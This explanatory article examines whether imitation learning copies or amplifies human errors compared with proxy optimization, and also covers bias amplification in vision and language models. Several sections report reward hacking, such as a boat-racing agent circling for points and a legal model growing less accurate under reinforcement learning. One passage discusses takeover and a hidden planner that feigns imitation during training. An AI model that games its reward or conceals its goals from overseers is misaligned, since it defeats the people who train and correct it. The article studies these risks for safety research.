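# Does imitating people copy their errors or amplify them?

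## What is the gap between what people do and what they value?

Developers train many AI systems, especially language models, to reproduce what people write and do. According to one argument in AI safety, a faithful imitator repeats human failings at the rate people show them, while a system that optimizes an inferred measure of human values exploits errors in that measure. This argument favors imitation only if the claim about imitators is true. An imitator that made human failings more common or more extreme would lose much of its advantage.

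These failings make up the *behavior-values gap*, the difference between what people do and what they would endorse doing on informed reflection. Economists draw a similar distinction. *How are Preferences Revealed?* (Beshears, Choi and colleagues, 2008) separates revealed preferences, the tastes that would make sense of a person's choices, from normative preferences, which represent the person's actual interests. It gives the example of four companies that changed the enrollment rule of their retirement savings plans. When new employees had to sign up, between 25% and 43% had joined six months after being hired. When the company enrolled them and let them opt out, between 86% and 96% were in the plan. Laibson (2010), a coauthor of the paper, gave a lecture audience figures for a typical firm: 40% join if they must apply, 50% if they need only check a box, 70% if they have to choose one way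 or the other, and 90% if enrollment is automatic. We can't tell from these rates alone which choice is the normative preference. A system that imitated the employees would stay out of the plan under one form and join it under another.

Part of the gap comes from accidents. The British workplace safety regulator, HSE, describes slips and lapses as actions that did not go as planned, typically during familiar work. A nurse who writes 50 milligrams instead of 5 would agree that it was wrong. Random errors like this scatter around what the person meant to do, and the scatter in human judgment can be large. Next Big Idea Club's *Noise*, a summary of a book on the subject, cites a study of criminal sentencing in which the average sentence was seven years and two randomly chosen judges differed by 3.5 years. Some of that spread presumably comes from judges who are consistently harsh or consistently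 lenient. Their differences look random only if all the judges are treated as a single *demonstrator*, meaning the person or population whose behavior a model learns to copy.

Biases push choices in the same direction every time, so observing a person more often will not average them away. Beshears and colleagues give a small example of present bias, the habit of giving extra weight to whatever is immediate. An investment takes 4 units of effort on the day and returns a benefit of 6 units a day later. The person gives everything that is not immediate half its weight. A week ahead, she values the investment at −2 + 3 = +1, so she plans to make it. On the day, she values it at −4 + 3 = −1, so she puts it off, and she will put it off again next week.

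People also make deliberate choices that they defend but would give up if they understood them better. An official might stand by a harsh rule for years and drop it after an afternoon with the people it harms. This part of the gap is the hardest to measure, because from outside such a choice looks just like a considered preference. Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, tried to tell the two apart using gambles. They first asked people whether they wanted certain rules of rational choice to decide for them, such as "if you prefer A to B and B to C, then you prefer A to C". About 85% did. When the same people then broke the rules in their actual choices, the experimenters showed them the conflict. In 47% of cases they changed the choice to fit the rule, in 13% they renounced the rule, and in just over a third they kept both.

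Nielsen and Rehbeck's result, which seems to show that many violations are mistakes by people's own standards, has not held up well. In *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026) removed the deliberately absurd rules that the original experiment had included as controls. They also laid out the gambles so that reasons for breaking a rule, such as avoiding later regret, were easy to see, and let people revise everything. Among the violations with a clear interpretation, roughly 70% were intentional and 30% were mistakes. In *Reconsidering mistakes*, Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026) reanalyzed the original experiment and ran a replication with 451 people. They found that people treat violations as mistakes for only two of the six rules. The measured gap therefore depends a good deal on how an experimenter invites people to reflect, and nobody has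 a single figure for it.

### Why the gap is hard to observe

A model may predict a person's behavior very well and still miss what the person values. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) makes this point with the example of someone who smokes every day and wishes to quit. The paper also presents an algorithm that allows for temptation when it infers preferences. Given a simulated person who ate at a donut shop twice and at a vegetarian cafe once, the algorithm assigned a probability of 0.59 to the person preferring the cafe. An algorithm that differed only in making no allowance for temptation concluded from the same three meals that the person preferred donuts.

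Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that the problem is general. Write a person's behavior as π = p(R), where R is a reward function standing for what the person values and p is a "planner", which covers all the reasoning, good and bad, that turns values into action. An observer sees π and wants R. But many pairs produce exactly the same π:

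- a perfectly rational planner, with a reward for doing precisely what the person did;
- a perfectly *anti*-rational planner, with the same reward turned upside down;
- a planner that ignores rewards altogether, with a reward of zero everywhere.

More data cannot help, since the proof already assumes complete knowledge of π. Armstrong and Mindermann show that preferring the simplest explanation fails too. The silly pairs above are among the simplest available, and for any sensible account of a person, there is another about equally complex that assigns them the opposite values. Inferring what someone values therefore requires an assumption from outside the data about which behavior counts as a mistake.

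Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, reaches the same conclusion informally. He argues that even a lookup table of everything a person would ever do would not determine what that person wants, and that for anyone hoping to do better than people, the model of human error is "the main affair". A large part of imitation's appeal is that an imitator can copy π without separating p from R, but it also never learns which parts of π were mistakes.

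People's own accounts of what they value can be unreliable. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (2022), a review of research on preferences, notes that people may not report their preferences honestly and that the wording of a question can sway them. They may also justify a choice after making it, and *A Theory of Ex Post Rationalization* (2021) points out that the reason they give a researcher may differ from the one they give themselves. Some researchers therefore study simulated humans instead. *Human irrationality* (2021) describes experiments of this kind, in which the experimenters know the simulated humans' true rewards because they wrote them.

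Most studies of whether models exaggerate human failings therefore measure a stand-in for this gap: how often a text shows a stereotype, how a group answers a survey question, or how often a player makes a wrong move. Some of these stand-ins are better than others. A chess player who blunders almost always wishes they had not, so a wrong move comes close to a true case of the gap. A writer who makes most nurses women may be biased or may be describing the local hospital, and might defend the choice however long they thought about it. A survey answer may not be a failing at all. If a model exaggerates one of these patterns, that is evidence about copying and amplification, but it takes a separate argument to show that the pattern is a case of people acting against their values.

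### Imitation and optimization

An *imitator* is a model that learns to predict what the demonstrator would do and then acts that way. In *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021) describe the aim as making events unfold much as they would have if the demonstrator had been acting all along. In practice, the model learns a probability for each response a person might give. The usual training loss is higher when the model gave less probability to the response a person actually made. On average, this loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match the demonstrator's.

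This is the formal basis for expecting imitators to copy errors. Cohen and Hutter build on it in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, where they argue that imitation training pushes a model toward being indistinguishable from humans, which they consider a safe target. Their concern is human extinction, but the same target also matters for error rates. A model that flattered people twice as often as its demonstrator would be easy to tell apart from the demonstrator, given enough answers. Even a perfect imitator performs only as well as its source, as *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) observes, and systems that do better typically act faster or smooth out human inconsistencies, so they are no longer only copying.

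*Optimization* means choosing the output with the highest score. If the score is a *proxy*, a measurable stand-in for what people value, optimization can select outputs that the proxy overrates.

A made-up adviser shows how these ideas fit together. Clients bring him routine questions, such as what a clause in a contract means, and touchy ones, such as whether their own business plan is any good. His answers fall out like this:

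| | Sound answer | Flattering falsehood | Reckless answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine questions | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| Touchy questions | 30% | 60% | 10% |

Suppose a model learns these probabilities perfectly. A procedure called *decoding* then turns them into a reply. One option is *sampling*, which draws each reply with the probability the model gives it. An imitator that samples tells flattering falsehoods on 30% of routine questions and 60% of touchy ones, just as the adviser does. Another option is to give the *mode*, the single most probable reply, every time. The mode is a sound answer for routine questions but a flattering falsehood for touchy ones.

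*Sharpening* is any step that moves probability from less likely outputs to more likely ones, often by lowering a setting called temperature. The extreme case is always giving the mode, the most likely output, which is a form of optimization with the model's own probability as the score. An imitator that sharpens is therefore no longer purely an imitator, even though its training hasn't changed.

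Real imitators learn imperfectly. We can measure their error with *total variation distance*, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any one event. The distance between the adviser's answers to routine questions and to touchy ones is 0.3, because the chance of a sound answer differs by 30 percentage points and no other event differs by more. A model within 0.05 of the adviser on routine questions would give reckless answers at most 15% of the time when it samples.

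A *base model* is a language model that has learned only to predict text. The assistants most people use have also gone through *post-training*, which is further training on chosen demonstrations, preferences or rewards. They are only partly imitators, so an exaggeration in their answers may not come from imitation.

### Amplification compared with what?

*Amplification* means showing an error or bias more often, or more strongly, than the demonstrator does in comparable situations. The demonstrator's own frequency is the *original rate*. Researchers often report the difference from the original rate in percentage points. This is easy to read, but it treats a rise from 50% to 54% the same as a rise from 95% to 99%, even though the second rise cuts the cases without the error by four fifths, from 5% to 1%.

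The *amplification slope* avoids this by working with log-odds. Let r be the share in the reference and s the share in the model's output. Across many cases, researchers fit

log(s / (1 − s)) = α + β · log(r / (1 − r)).

If α is zero, a slope β of 1 means the model copies the reference share, and a slope above 1 means it exaggerates whichever side is already ahead. An even split stays even at any slope. For example, if 70% of the reference stories about pharmacists have a woman in the role, the odds are 7 to 3. A slope of 2 squares them to 49 to 9, which raises the model's share to 84%.

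Che, Haque and colleagues (2026), in *Who Gets Unmasked?*, fitted this equation to LLaDA, a language model that fills in text over several steps instead of writing from left to right. Across 60 occupations, its default decoding had a slope of 1.80, measured against the model's own probability that the main character is a woman. For managers, that probability was 66%, and a slope of 1.80 alone would have raised it to about 77%, but the manager was a woman in only 21% of the stories. Che and colleagues found a separate lean toward men, even in occupations where the model was evenly divided. Reporting only the slope would hide this lean.

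Measuring amplification requires comparing the imitator with the adviser on the same mix of questions. Suppose the adviser gets equal numbers of routine and touchy questions and flatters in 45% of his answers overall. A perfect imitator tested only on touchy questions flatters in 60% of its answers, just as the adviser does on those questions. Comparing that 60% with the adviser's overall 45% would wrongly suggest 15 points of amplification.

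Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023), in *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, compared pictures from the image generator Stable Diffusion with the captioned images in its training data. Women appear in 25% of the training images whose captions mention an engineer, but in only 10% of the generated images of engineers. However, caption writers tend to state a person's gender when it is unexpected. In the training data, captions give the gender of 68% of female mechanics but only 30% of male ones. The test prompts never mention gender, and among training images of engineers whose captions also leave it out, 10% show women, the same share as in the generated images.

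To test whether imitation copies or amplifies errors, it is best to compare a model's output with training data from situations that match the test, since that is the behavior the model learned to copy. Comparing the output with the model's own probabilities shows only what decoding adds, and those probabilities can already contain a stereotype. LLaDA's probabilities for women in different jobs closely follow the ranking in American employment statistics (a correlation of 0.80), so decoding that matched them exactly would still reproduce the pattern. The comparison with living people matters most to anyone who has to use the system, but it is also the easiest to misread. A model can match its training data perfectly and still show a stereotype more often than the public does, because the people who write captions, stories and forum posts are not representative of the public.

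## Why would optimization widen the gap and imitation only copy it?

Spelled out, the argument for imitating people instead of optimizing an inferred measure of their values goes like this:

1. In any kind of situation, people act against their own values at some rate.
2. A perfect imitator that samples gives each response with the same probability as the demonstrator.
3. Expected harm depends only on the situations and on those probabilities, so the imitator does exactly as much harm as the demonstrator on average.
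4. An optimizer pursues a proxy, and any proxy for human values contains errors.
5. The response with the highest proxy score tends to be one that the proxy overrates.
6. So the optimizer shows some failings much more often than people do, while the imitator shows them at the original rate.

Few people would dispute that there is a gap between people's behavior and their values, whatever its size, and the premise about perfect imitators is true by definition. The claims about expected harm and overrated responses need more justification.

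### The arithmetic of copying

Give each response y in situation x a harm score h(x, y) between 0 and 1, and let p(y | x) be the probability that the demonstrator responds that way. The expected harm in that situation is

H(p) = Σ p(y | x) · h(x, y),

where the sum runs over all possible responses. The probabilities enter only as weights, which is what it means for H to be linear in p. An imitator with the same weights gets the same total. This holds for every possible set of harm scores at once, so nobody has to know what the scores are.

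Suppose the adviser's sound answers do no harm, his flattering falsehoods do 0.2 units of harm and his reckless answers do 1. On routine questions he gives these answers 60%, 30% and 10% of the time, so his expected harm is 0.3 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.16. A perfect imitator that samples gives the same answers at the same rates, so its expected harm is also 0.16. An imitator that sharpens gives them at different rates, so the guarantee doesn't cover it, and its expected harm may be lower or higher.

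For an imperfect imitator, suppose the total variation distance from the demonstrator is at most d. The most damaging error it could make is to take probability away from harmless responses and give it to the most harmful ones. It can move at most d in this way, and each unit of probability it moves adds at most 1 to the harm. So

H(imitator) ≤ H(demonstrator) + d.

A model within 0.05 of the adviser on routine questions has an expected harm of at most 0.21. It reaches 0.21 if it gives sound answers 5 percentage points less often and reckless answers 5 percentage points more often.

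Training reduces d indirectly, by lowering the model's prediction loss. The average amount by which this loss exceeds the lowest achievable loss is the *KL divergence*, a measure of how far one distribution is from another. Pinsker's inequality guarantees that d is at most √(KL/2), so an excess loss of 0.005 per answer keeps d at or below 0.05. But an excess of 0.005 per *word* adds up to 1 over a 200-word answer, and the inequality then guarantees only that d is at most 0.71. Developers also can't observe the excess directly, because nobody knows exactly how unpredictable people are.

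The bound is weak for rare acts, since an extra 0.05 is far larger than a one-in-a-million error rate, and it applies only where the model is that close to the demonstrator. It also assumes that an answer does the same harm whether one adviser gives it to a few clients or one model gives it to millions. Within those limits, the arithmetic supports the claim that imitation only copies errors.

### What a maximizer picks

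A response's proxy score is its true value plus an error, so a response can score highest because it is good or because it is overrated. Choosing the highest score doesn't distinguish between the two. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, compare this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has usually overestimated the item's worth.

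Suppose the adviser's firm grades answers by how delighted the client looks on the way out:

| | True value | Error | Proxy score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound answer | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Flattering falsehood | 0.8 | +0.3 | 1.1 |
| Reckless answer | 0 | +1.5 | 1.5 |

Reckless answers were the adviser's worst failing, and he gave them 10% of the time. A system that maximizes this score gives them every time, so optimization has made the failing ten times as frequent.

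A sensible firm would notice a proxy this bad, but *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a small example in which the proxy looks fine. A model produces two ordinary responses 49% of the time each, with true acceptability 0.9 and 0.6, and a third response 2% of the time, with acceptability 0.4. Their proxy scores are 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64. Across the model's normal output, the proxy tracks acceptability well (the correlation works out to about 0.88) because the bad response is so rare. But the bad response has the highest proxy score, so a maximizer gives it every time, and average acceptability drops from 0.74 to 0.4.

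It doesn't follow that optimizing a flawed proxy always makes things worse. If value and error are independent and both follow a bell curve, a response that scores s above average has an expected true value above average of

s · Var(value) / (Var(value) + Var(error)).

If true quality and scoring error have equal variances, a response that scores 4 points above average is really 2 points above average. Half the apparent gain is error, but the other half is real, so more optimization still helps. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) gives the example of picking basketball players by height. The chosen players will disappoint anyone who expected skill to rise exactly in line with height, but they will probably still beat a random team. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) notes that if a proxy overrates everything by the same constant, it ranks responses exactly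 as the true value would, so optimizing it causes no decline.

Winners do tend to be overrated, but the conclusion also requires the errors to be large among the responses that optimization favors. Khalaf and colleagues proved that only four outcomes are possible for a family of methods that includes *best-of-n*, which draws n responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. As n grows, the true value may improve throughout, get worse throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise.

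Reward models learn from ordinary responses, so their scores are least reliable for unusual ones, which hard optimization tends to produce. If longer answers were better in the training data, for example, a reward model may keep giving higher scores for length after the extra words have stopped helping. This is one form of the *Goodhart effect*, the tendency of a proxy to diverge from its target when it is optimized. Demski and Garrabrant consider this form especially worrying because the problem may not be visible under weak optimization.

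*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) describes a boat-racing game in which a program learned to circle a lagoon and hit the same targets repeatedly, earning points while losing every race. Everitt and colleagues considered assuming that proxies are never off by more than a small amount, which would keep the damage small, but they set that assumption aside because failures like the boat's combine a high score with almost no real value. In another of their examples, which is closer to human values, a system watches a supervisor, wrongly infers from an action that the supervisor wants to stay in some state, and then steers toward that state.

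They also proved that if nothing limits how the proxy can be wrong, every strategy's worst-case shortfall is at least half as large as the worst strategy's. This applies to imitation too, because the shortfall is measured against the best possible result, and a perfect imitator is guaranteed only to do as well as the demonstrator.

### How the curve looks in experiments

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured an effect that researchers had often noticed but rarely quantified. Collecting enough human ratings would have cost too much, so Gao and colleagues used a large reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters. They trained smaller proxy models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on the large model's choices between pairs of responses. They then optimized a language model's responses against each proxy,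 using best-of-n or reinforcement learning, and recorded the large model's "gold" score as optimization progressed.

The gold score rose at first and then fell, while the proxy score went on rising. For best-of-n, a simple formula fitted the results:

gold score = u(α − βu).

Here u is the square root of the KL divergence between the optimized responses and the original ones. The gold score starts at zero, peaks at u = α/(2β), and falls back to zero at u = α/β. The formula was chosen from experiments with n up to 1,000, and it then predicted the results for n up to 60,000. Larger proxies had a smaller β, so the gold score peaked later. A larger language model started out better but over-optimized the same proxy by about the same amount.

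Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the exercise with newer models, using a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. Their question was how much preference data a developer needs in order to optimize harder. They trained proxies on anywhere from 600 to 300,000 comparisons and looked for the best gold score each could reach. In a simplified mathematical model, they proved that the achievable gain grows roughly as

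√min(log M, K),

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence that the developer allows. Once K passes log M, more optimization brings no further gain and risks exploiting the proxy's errors. Doubling the useful amount of optimization therefore takes roughly the *square* of the data. For the smallest proxy, √log M explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gold scores, against 57.1% for a straight line in M. (Plain log M did almost as well, at 99.0%, so the experiment doesn't settle the exact curve.)

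Both studies use one model to stand in for people. Gao and colleagues point out that this leaves out another source of error, the mismatch between the ratings people give and what they want. Exam-style questions avoid some of this problem because they have right answers. *Better Call Reward* (2026) followed a legal reasoning model through reinforcement learning and tested it on 84 questions at three early points. Between the first and last of these, the proxy reward rose from −0.350 to −0.088 while accuracy fell from 50% to 33%, so any early improvement had ended by the first measurement. On a larger set of 320 questions, the fully trained model got 141 wrong that it had previously got right, and got only 4 right that it had previously got wrong. Its answers also became longer, with more citations and more legal jargon.

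In the gold-model studies, the gold score rose at first, so moderate optimization beat plain sampling from the original model. A developer who only copies therefore gives up a real improvement. But the proxy score looks just as good after the gold score peaks as before, which makes it hard to know when to stop optimizing.

### Between copying and maximizing

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed the *quantilizer* as a way to get some of the improvement while limiting the damage. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarizes the idea. A quantilizer ranks the demonstrator's possible responses by proxy score and keeps only the top fraction q, counting each response by how often the demonstrator gives it. Then it samples from the responses that remain.

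With q = 0.5, selection keeps half of the adviser's answers, including all the reckless ones, because they have the highest proxy score. The reckless share therefore rises from 10 of every 100 answers to 10 of every 50, or from 10% to 20%.

The same reasoning gives a general bound. Throwing away everything outside the top fraction q means scaling up what remains by 1/q, so no response becomes more than 1/q times as likely as before. If Q is the quantilizer's distribution, then

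H(Q) = Σ Q(y | x) · h(x, y) ≤ (1/q) Σ p(y | x) · h(x, y) = H(p)/q.

A quantilizer that keeps the top 10% can do at most ten times the demonstrator's expected harm. On the adviser's routine questions, with the delighted-client score as the proxy, the figures are:

| Fraction kept | Sound | Flattering | Reckless | Expected harm | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (imitation) | 60% | 30% | 10% | 0.16 | 0.16 |
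| 0.5 | 20% | 60% | 20% | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| 0.25 | 0% | 60% | 40% | 0.52 | 0.64 |
| 0.1 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 1 | 1 |

At q = 0.5 the harm reaches its limit exactly, because every harmful answer lies in the half that the quantilizer keeps. With a proxy this bad, imitation is the best choice. With the better proxy from *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, keeping the top half raises average acceptability from 0.74 to 0.88, since the quantilizer drops the mediocre response and the bad one still appears only 4% of the time. Keeping the top 5% lowers the average to 0.70, which is worse than imitation. Gao and colleagues found the same pattern of rise and fall in their experiments.

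Imitation and maximization are therefore two ends of one scale. At q = 1 the quantilizer copies the demonstrator, and as q nears zero it approaches a maximizer that chooses among things the demonstrator might do. Best-of-n also fits on this scale. It can select a response only if it is among the n the model draws, so it makes any response at most n times as likely as it was under the model and multiplies expected harm by at most n.

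*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) shows that this compromise offers the best guarantee when the proxy can overrate actions without limit but can underrate them only up to some fixed amount. If the proxy can also miss benefits of any size, hidden benefits may offset hidden harms in the demonstrator's average, and a quantilizer might keep the harms and drop the benefits. Carey proved that when error has no limit in either direction, exact imitation is the only strategy with any guarantee. This is probably the strongest formal support for copying, though the theorem assumes that the demonstrator's behavior is adequate on average in whatever the proxy leaves out.

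Carey also tested the idea on three simulated tasks with misleading proxies. In one, a hopping robot earned reward for leaning forward instead of moving forward. On all three tasks, the maximizer scored well on the proxy but badly on the real goal, and the quantilizers beat it. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 did much better than plain imitation on the hopping robot task, but quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation on the other two.

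The bound also gets weaker when choices build on each other. Suppose a client loses everything only after ten reckless answers in a row, and the adviser gives each one with probability 0.1. The chance of ruin is then 0.1 to the tenth power. A quantilizer with q = 0.5 that treats each question separately doubles the chance of each reckless answer, which makes ruin 1,024 times as likely. A perfect imitator leaves the probability of ruin unchanged, however long the sequence. MIRI acknowledges that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games and that the method depends on a good starting distribution. Demski and Garrabrant add that lowering q may seem to improve performance right up to a sudden failure, so a developer who watches only the results will be tempted to keep lowering it.

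### Doing better than the demonstrator

Building a better proxy, the obvious alternative, requires inferring a person's goals from their behavior. Christiano calls one version of this the *easy goal inference problem* because it assumes a complete lookup table of the person's behavior and unlimited computing power. He considers even this version wide open.

Although a more accurate model is usually better in machine learning, Christiano observes that a perfectly accurate model of a person leads "exactly to human mimicry and no farther". Doing better than the person requires a model of their mistakes, and existing models of mistakes tend to be very simple. One common model assumes that people choose at random but are more likely to choose better options.

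The adviser shows how that assumption can go wrong. In its usual mathematical form, the probability of a response is proportional to the exponential of its value. The inferred value is then the logarithm of the probability, up to a scale and a constant, so the most common response has the highest inferred value. This works on routine questions, where the most common answer is sound and the system discards the rest as mistakes. On touchy questions, the adviser tells flattering falsehoods 60% of the time, so the system infers that he values them most, and it tells them 100% of the time.

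In this case the system has perfect data about the adviser's behavior, and all the amplification comes from a wrong assumption about his mistakes. It also chooses the same output as an imitator that always gives the most likely one, so optimizing inferred values and sharpening an imitator can produce the same result.

Christiano thinks simple error models are good enough in narrow domains, such as driving from one place to another, where people behave roughly rationally. He doubts they would work for designing a city or running a company. If he is right, the argument for imitation is stronger where people can't agree on what the mistakes are than where mistakes are easy to recognize.

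### Two broader cases for imitation

Cohen and Hutter (*AI Magazine*, November 2025) dispute the claim that imitation could lead to human extinction. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few who did would accept extinction. A model that seized control and then let everyone die would be a terrible imitation of a person, and easy to tell apart from one. An advanced imitation learner probably imitates people well, so they conclude that it probably wouldn't do this.

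Cohen and Hutter also answer six objections. One is that a learner might find "achieve this goal as well as possible" a simpler explanation of human behavior than "achieve it as a person would", and so become an optimizer by accident. They reply that a predictor has to account for all of its data, and that even people's most careful work looks nothing like taking over the world to make sure of success. Another objection is that the model might contain a hidden planner that imitates faithfully during training and pursues its own goals afterward. They answer that during training such a planner would have nothing useful to do except approve the output of the part that actually imitates, so training would tend to replace it with something simpler. They admit that this argument isn't conclusive.

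Their conclusion depends on the learner being advanced enough to imitate well. It doesn't carry over to error rates, because it covers something people have never done. People flatter, procrastinate and miscalculate every day, so a model that does the same is imitating them well. The total variation bound doesn't establish their conclusion, because a model can be very close to people on average and still do something no person would.

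A broader argument for imitation is that a faithful simulation of a person would be aligned with that person. An aligned AI has to represent someone's values in detail and keep acting on them, and the second is surprisingly hard to achieve reliably. The simulation would do both because it would pursue the person's values in the same way the person does. Developers could then run it faster as hardware improves and have it work on the remaining problems of AI safety.

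In this case, the simulation has to stay faithful in new circumstances and over long periods, and developers have to prevent training from producing a system that resembles the person only in familiar situations. They would also need a safe way for the simulated person to improve itself. Even if they managed all of this, a simulation that pursues values *in the same way the person does* would reproduce the person's biases and lapses. If a researcher tends to put off tedious checks, the simulation would too, even while working a thousand times faster.

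So a perfect imitator of the adviser gives reckless answers to 10% of routine questions. If the adviser becomes more careful after a client complains, the imitator will keep giving reckless answers at the old rate until someone retrains it. A developer who wants to lower that rate without waiting for the adviser to improve has to decide which of his answers were mistakes.

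## Do trained models show stereotypes more often than their data do?

A model that imitates its data perfectly and samples its outputs can't show a stereotype more often than the data do. If a real model does, and it has had no further training on preferences or rewards, then it learned imperfectly, it chooses its outputs by some rule other than sampling, or researchers compared it with the wrong data. Studies of gender in photographs include cases of all three.

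Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Men Also Like Shopping*, gave the problem its best-known measurement. They studied programs that label several connected things in a photo at once. One of their datasets, imSitu, gives each photo a verb, such as *cooking*, and nouns for the roles in the scene, including the *agent*, the one who does the cooking. They kept 212 verbs for things that people do, with about 60,000 photos, and computed a bias score for each verb:

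b(verb, woman) = c(verb, woman) / (c(verb, woman) + c(verb, man)),

where c counts the photos with that verb and that agent. In the training photos, women were the agents in about two thirds of the cooking scenes. In the trained model's labels for new photos, they were the agents in 84%. Averaged over all verbs, and counted in whichever direction each verb already leaned, the increase was 0.050, or 5 percentage points.

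Only 46% of the verbs showed any amplification, but amplification averaged 7.2 points among verbs for which one gender filled more than 70% of the roles. *Serving* went from 60% women to 88%, and *tuning* went from 88% men to 100%. The average increase was 3.6 points on COCO, a second collection, where the model names the objects in a photo and the person's gender.

Zhao and colleagues then reduced the amplification without retraining the model. Ordinarily, the program gives each photo the labels with the highest score. Their correction labels the whole batch of photos together, choosing the labels with the highest total score that keep each verb's gender ratio within 0.05 of its ratio in the training data. An exact solution is hard to compute, so the procedure adds a penalty for each ratio outside this range, relabels every photo, adjusts the penalties and repeats. This cut the mean amplification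 from 0.050 to 0.024 on one set of new photos and from 0.042 to 0.025 on another. Accuracy on the first set fell only slightly, from 24.07% to 23.97%. Since the model's scores for each photo did not change, a good part of the amplification depended on how the program turned scores into labels.

### Nurses and doctors

Choosing the best label can exaggerate a pattern even if the model has learned exactly the right probabilities. Taori and Hashimoto (2022), in *Data Feedback Loops*, illustrate this with photos of female healthcare workers who could be either nurses or doctors. Nothing in the pictures tells the two apart, and two thirds of the women are nurses. The most accurate classifier says "nurse" every time, which is right 67% of the time but makes every doctor disappear. A sampler says "nurse" for a random two thirds of the photos. It keeps the original rate, but it is right only

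2/3 × 2/3 + 1/3 × 1/3 = 5/9,

or 56% of the time. A developer who judges the two by accuracy will therefore pick the one that exaggerates.

Real collections mix clear photos with unclear ones. Suppose half the pictures include a readable name badge. The classifier gets these right and calls everyone else a nurse, so its share of nurses is 1/2 × 2/3 + 1/2 × 1, or 83%. That is about the size of the jump for cooking. (What counts here is whether the *model* can tell, and a photo that is obvious to a person may still be a coin toss to the model.)

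Taori and Hashimoto trained their own model on imSitu and looked at the activities in which women made up 60% to 80% of the agents. Women's share across these activities was 70% in the data and 90% in the model's predictions, and it rose further when they retrained the model on its own labels.

The nurse example can't fully explain the amplification. If the same fraction of photos were unclear for every activity, activities with a slight majority would show the biggest jumps, because they have the most minority cases to mislabel. But Zhao and colleagues found bigger jumps for the most lopsided activities, so some of the amplification must depend on what the model has learned or on how they measured it.

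### Problems with the first measure

Wang and Russakovsky (2021), in *Directional Bias Amplification*, reexamined the COCO predictions and found that Zhao and colleagues' formula could get the direction of a stereotype wrong. COCO has about 2.5 times as many men as women. Men appear in 56% of the photos with ovens, so the formula treats ovens as a male object, although men are less likely than women to be pictured with one. In the trained model's predictions, the share of oven photos with men was 10 percentage points lower. The formula counts this as a reduction in bias, but the model had exaggerated the link between women and ovens. With more than two groups, the formula can also miss changes for groups that are underrepresented in an activity.

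Their own measure first asks whether a group and an object appear together more often than chance would predict from how common each is. Then it separates two effects. Let A mean that the person belongs to the group, let T mean that the object is present, and let a hat mark the model's prediction:

- gender affecting the object label: P(T̂ | A) − P(T | A);
- the object affecting the gender label: P(Â | T) − P(A | T).

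If the group and the object appear together less often than chance, the sign flips, so a positive number always means amplification.

Keyboards show why the separation is useful. Men appear in 70% of the COCO photos with keyboards and in 83% of the photos where the model reported one. The model predicted "man" too often when a keyboard was present, for 78% of those photos instead of 70%. It did not report keyboards too often in photos of men, where it reported them in 0.20% of photos when 0.32% had one. An application that doesn't need to predict gender could avoid the gender error by not predicting it.

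Wang and Russakovsky also covered up the people in the photos, partly and then completely. The old measure rose from 0.010 to 0.019, as if hiding people's gender made the model more biased overall. On the separated measures, the effect of gender on object labels fell from about 0.001 to −0.005, while the effect of objects on gender labels rose from 0.027 to 0.049. With the person hidden, the model could guess gender only from the surroundings, much as the classifier guesses "nurse" when a photo gives it nothing else to go on.

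In Wang and Russakovsky's test on COCO, the model labeled the person a man in 75.6% of the photos, but only 71.2% showed men. They moved the cutoff for saying "man" until the predicted share matched the data. By the old measure, this reduced amplification from 0.040 to 0.001, while the more elaborate correction by Zhao and colleagues had reduced it only to 0.021. Almost all of the net amplification therefore came from where the cutoff was set, though an average that close to zero may still include exaggerations in opposite directions that cancel out.

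Any single amplification figure should be treated with caution. Networks that differ only in their random starting point can be about equally accurate and still differ a good deal in amplification, yet 25 of the 48 recent fairness papers that Wang and Russakovsky checked gave no error bars. The reference used to measure amplification can matter even more. Wang and Russakovsky tested FitBERT, a language model that fills in blanks, on sentences about occupations. Its pronoun choices showed an amplification of 0.137 relative to an even split between "he" and "she". The figure was 0.037, only just distinguishable from zero, relative to Wikipedia, one of the sources of its training data. The same choices counted as a reduction relative to American employment statistics, with a figure of −0.125.

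### What makes a classifier exaggerate

Studies of real photos can't easily vary one cause at a time, so Hall, van der Maaten and colleagues (2022) built an artificial stereotype in *A Systematic Study of Bias Amplification*. They randomly divided the categories of a standard image collection into a "positive" and a "negative" half and trained networks to tell the halves apart. They also inverted some of the pictures to represent a trait like gender, which is visible and correlates with the answer but doesn't determine it. In one setting, they inverted 20% of the positive pictures and 80% of the negative ones, so a network that used only inversion would be right 80% of the time.

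The networks exaggerated the link between inversion and class at nearly every intermediate strength. They exaggerated it most early in training, when they could detect inversion but recognize little else. They quickly became accurate on pictures that fitted the pattern but stayed inaccurate on the exceptions for much longer. When Hall and colleagues swapped the roles, so that inversion was the class to predict and the picture's content was the group, the networks weakened the link early in training. In another experiment, Hall and colleagues blended a picture showing the group with one showing the class. The networks amplified the link when the group was easier to see than the class, and weakened it when the group was faint.

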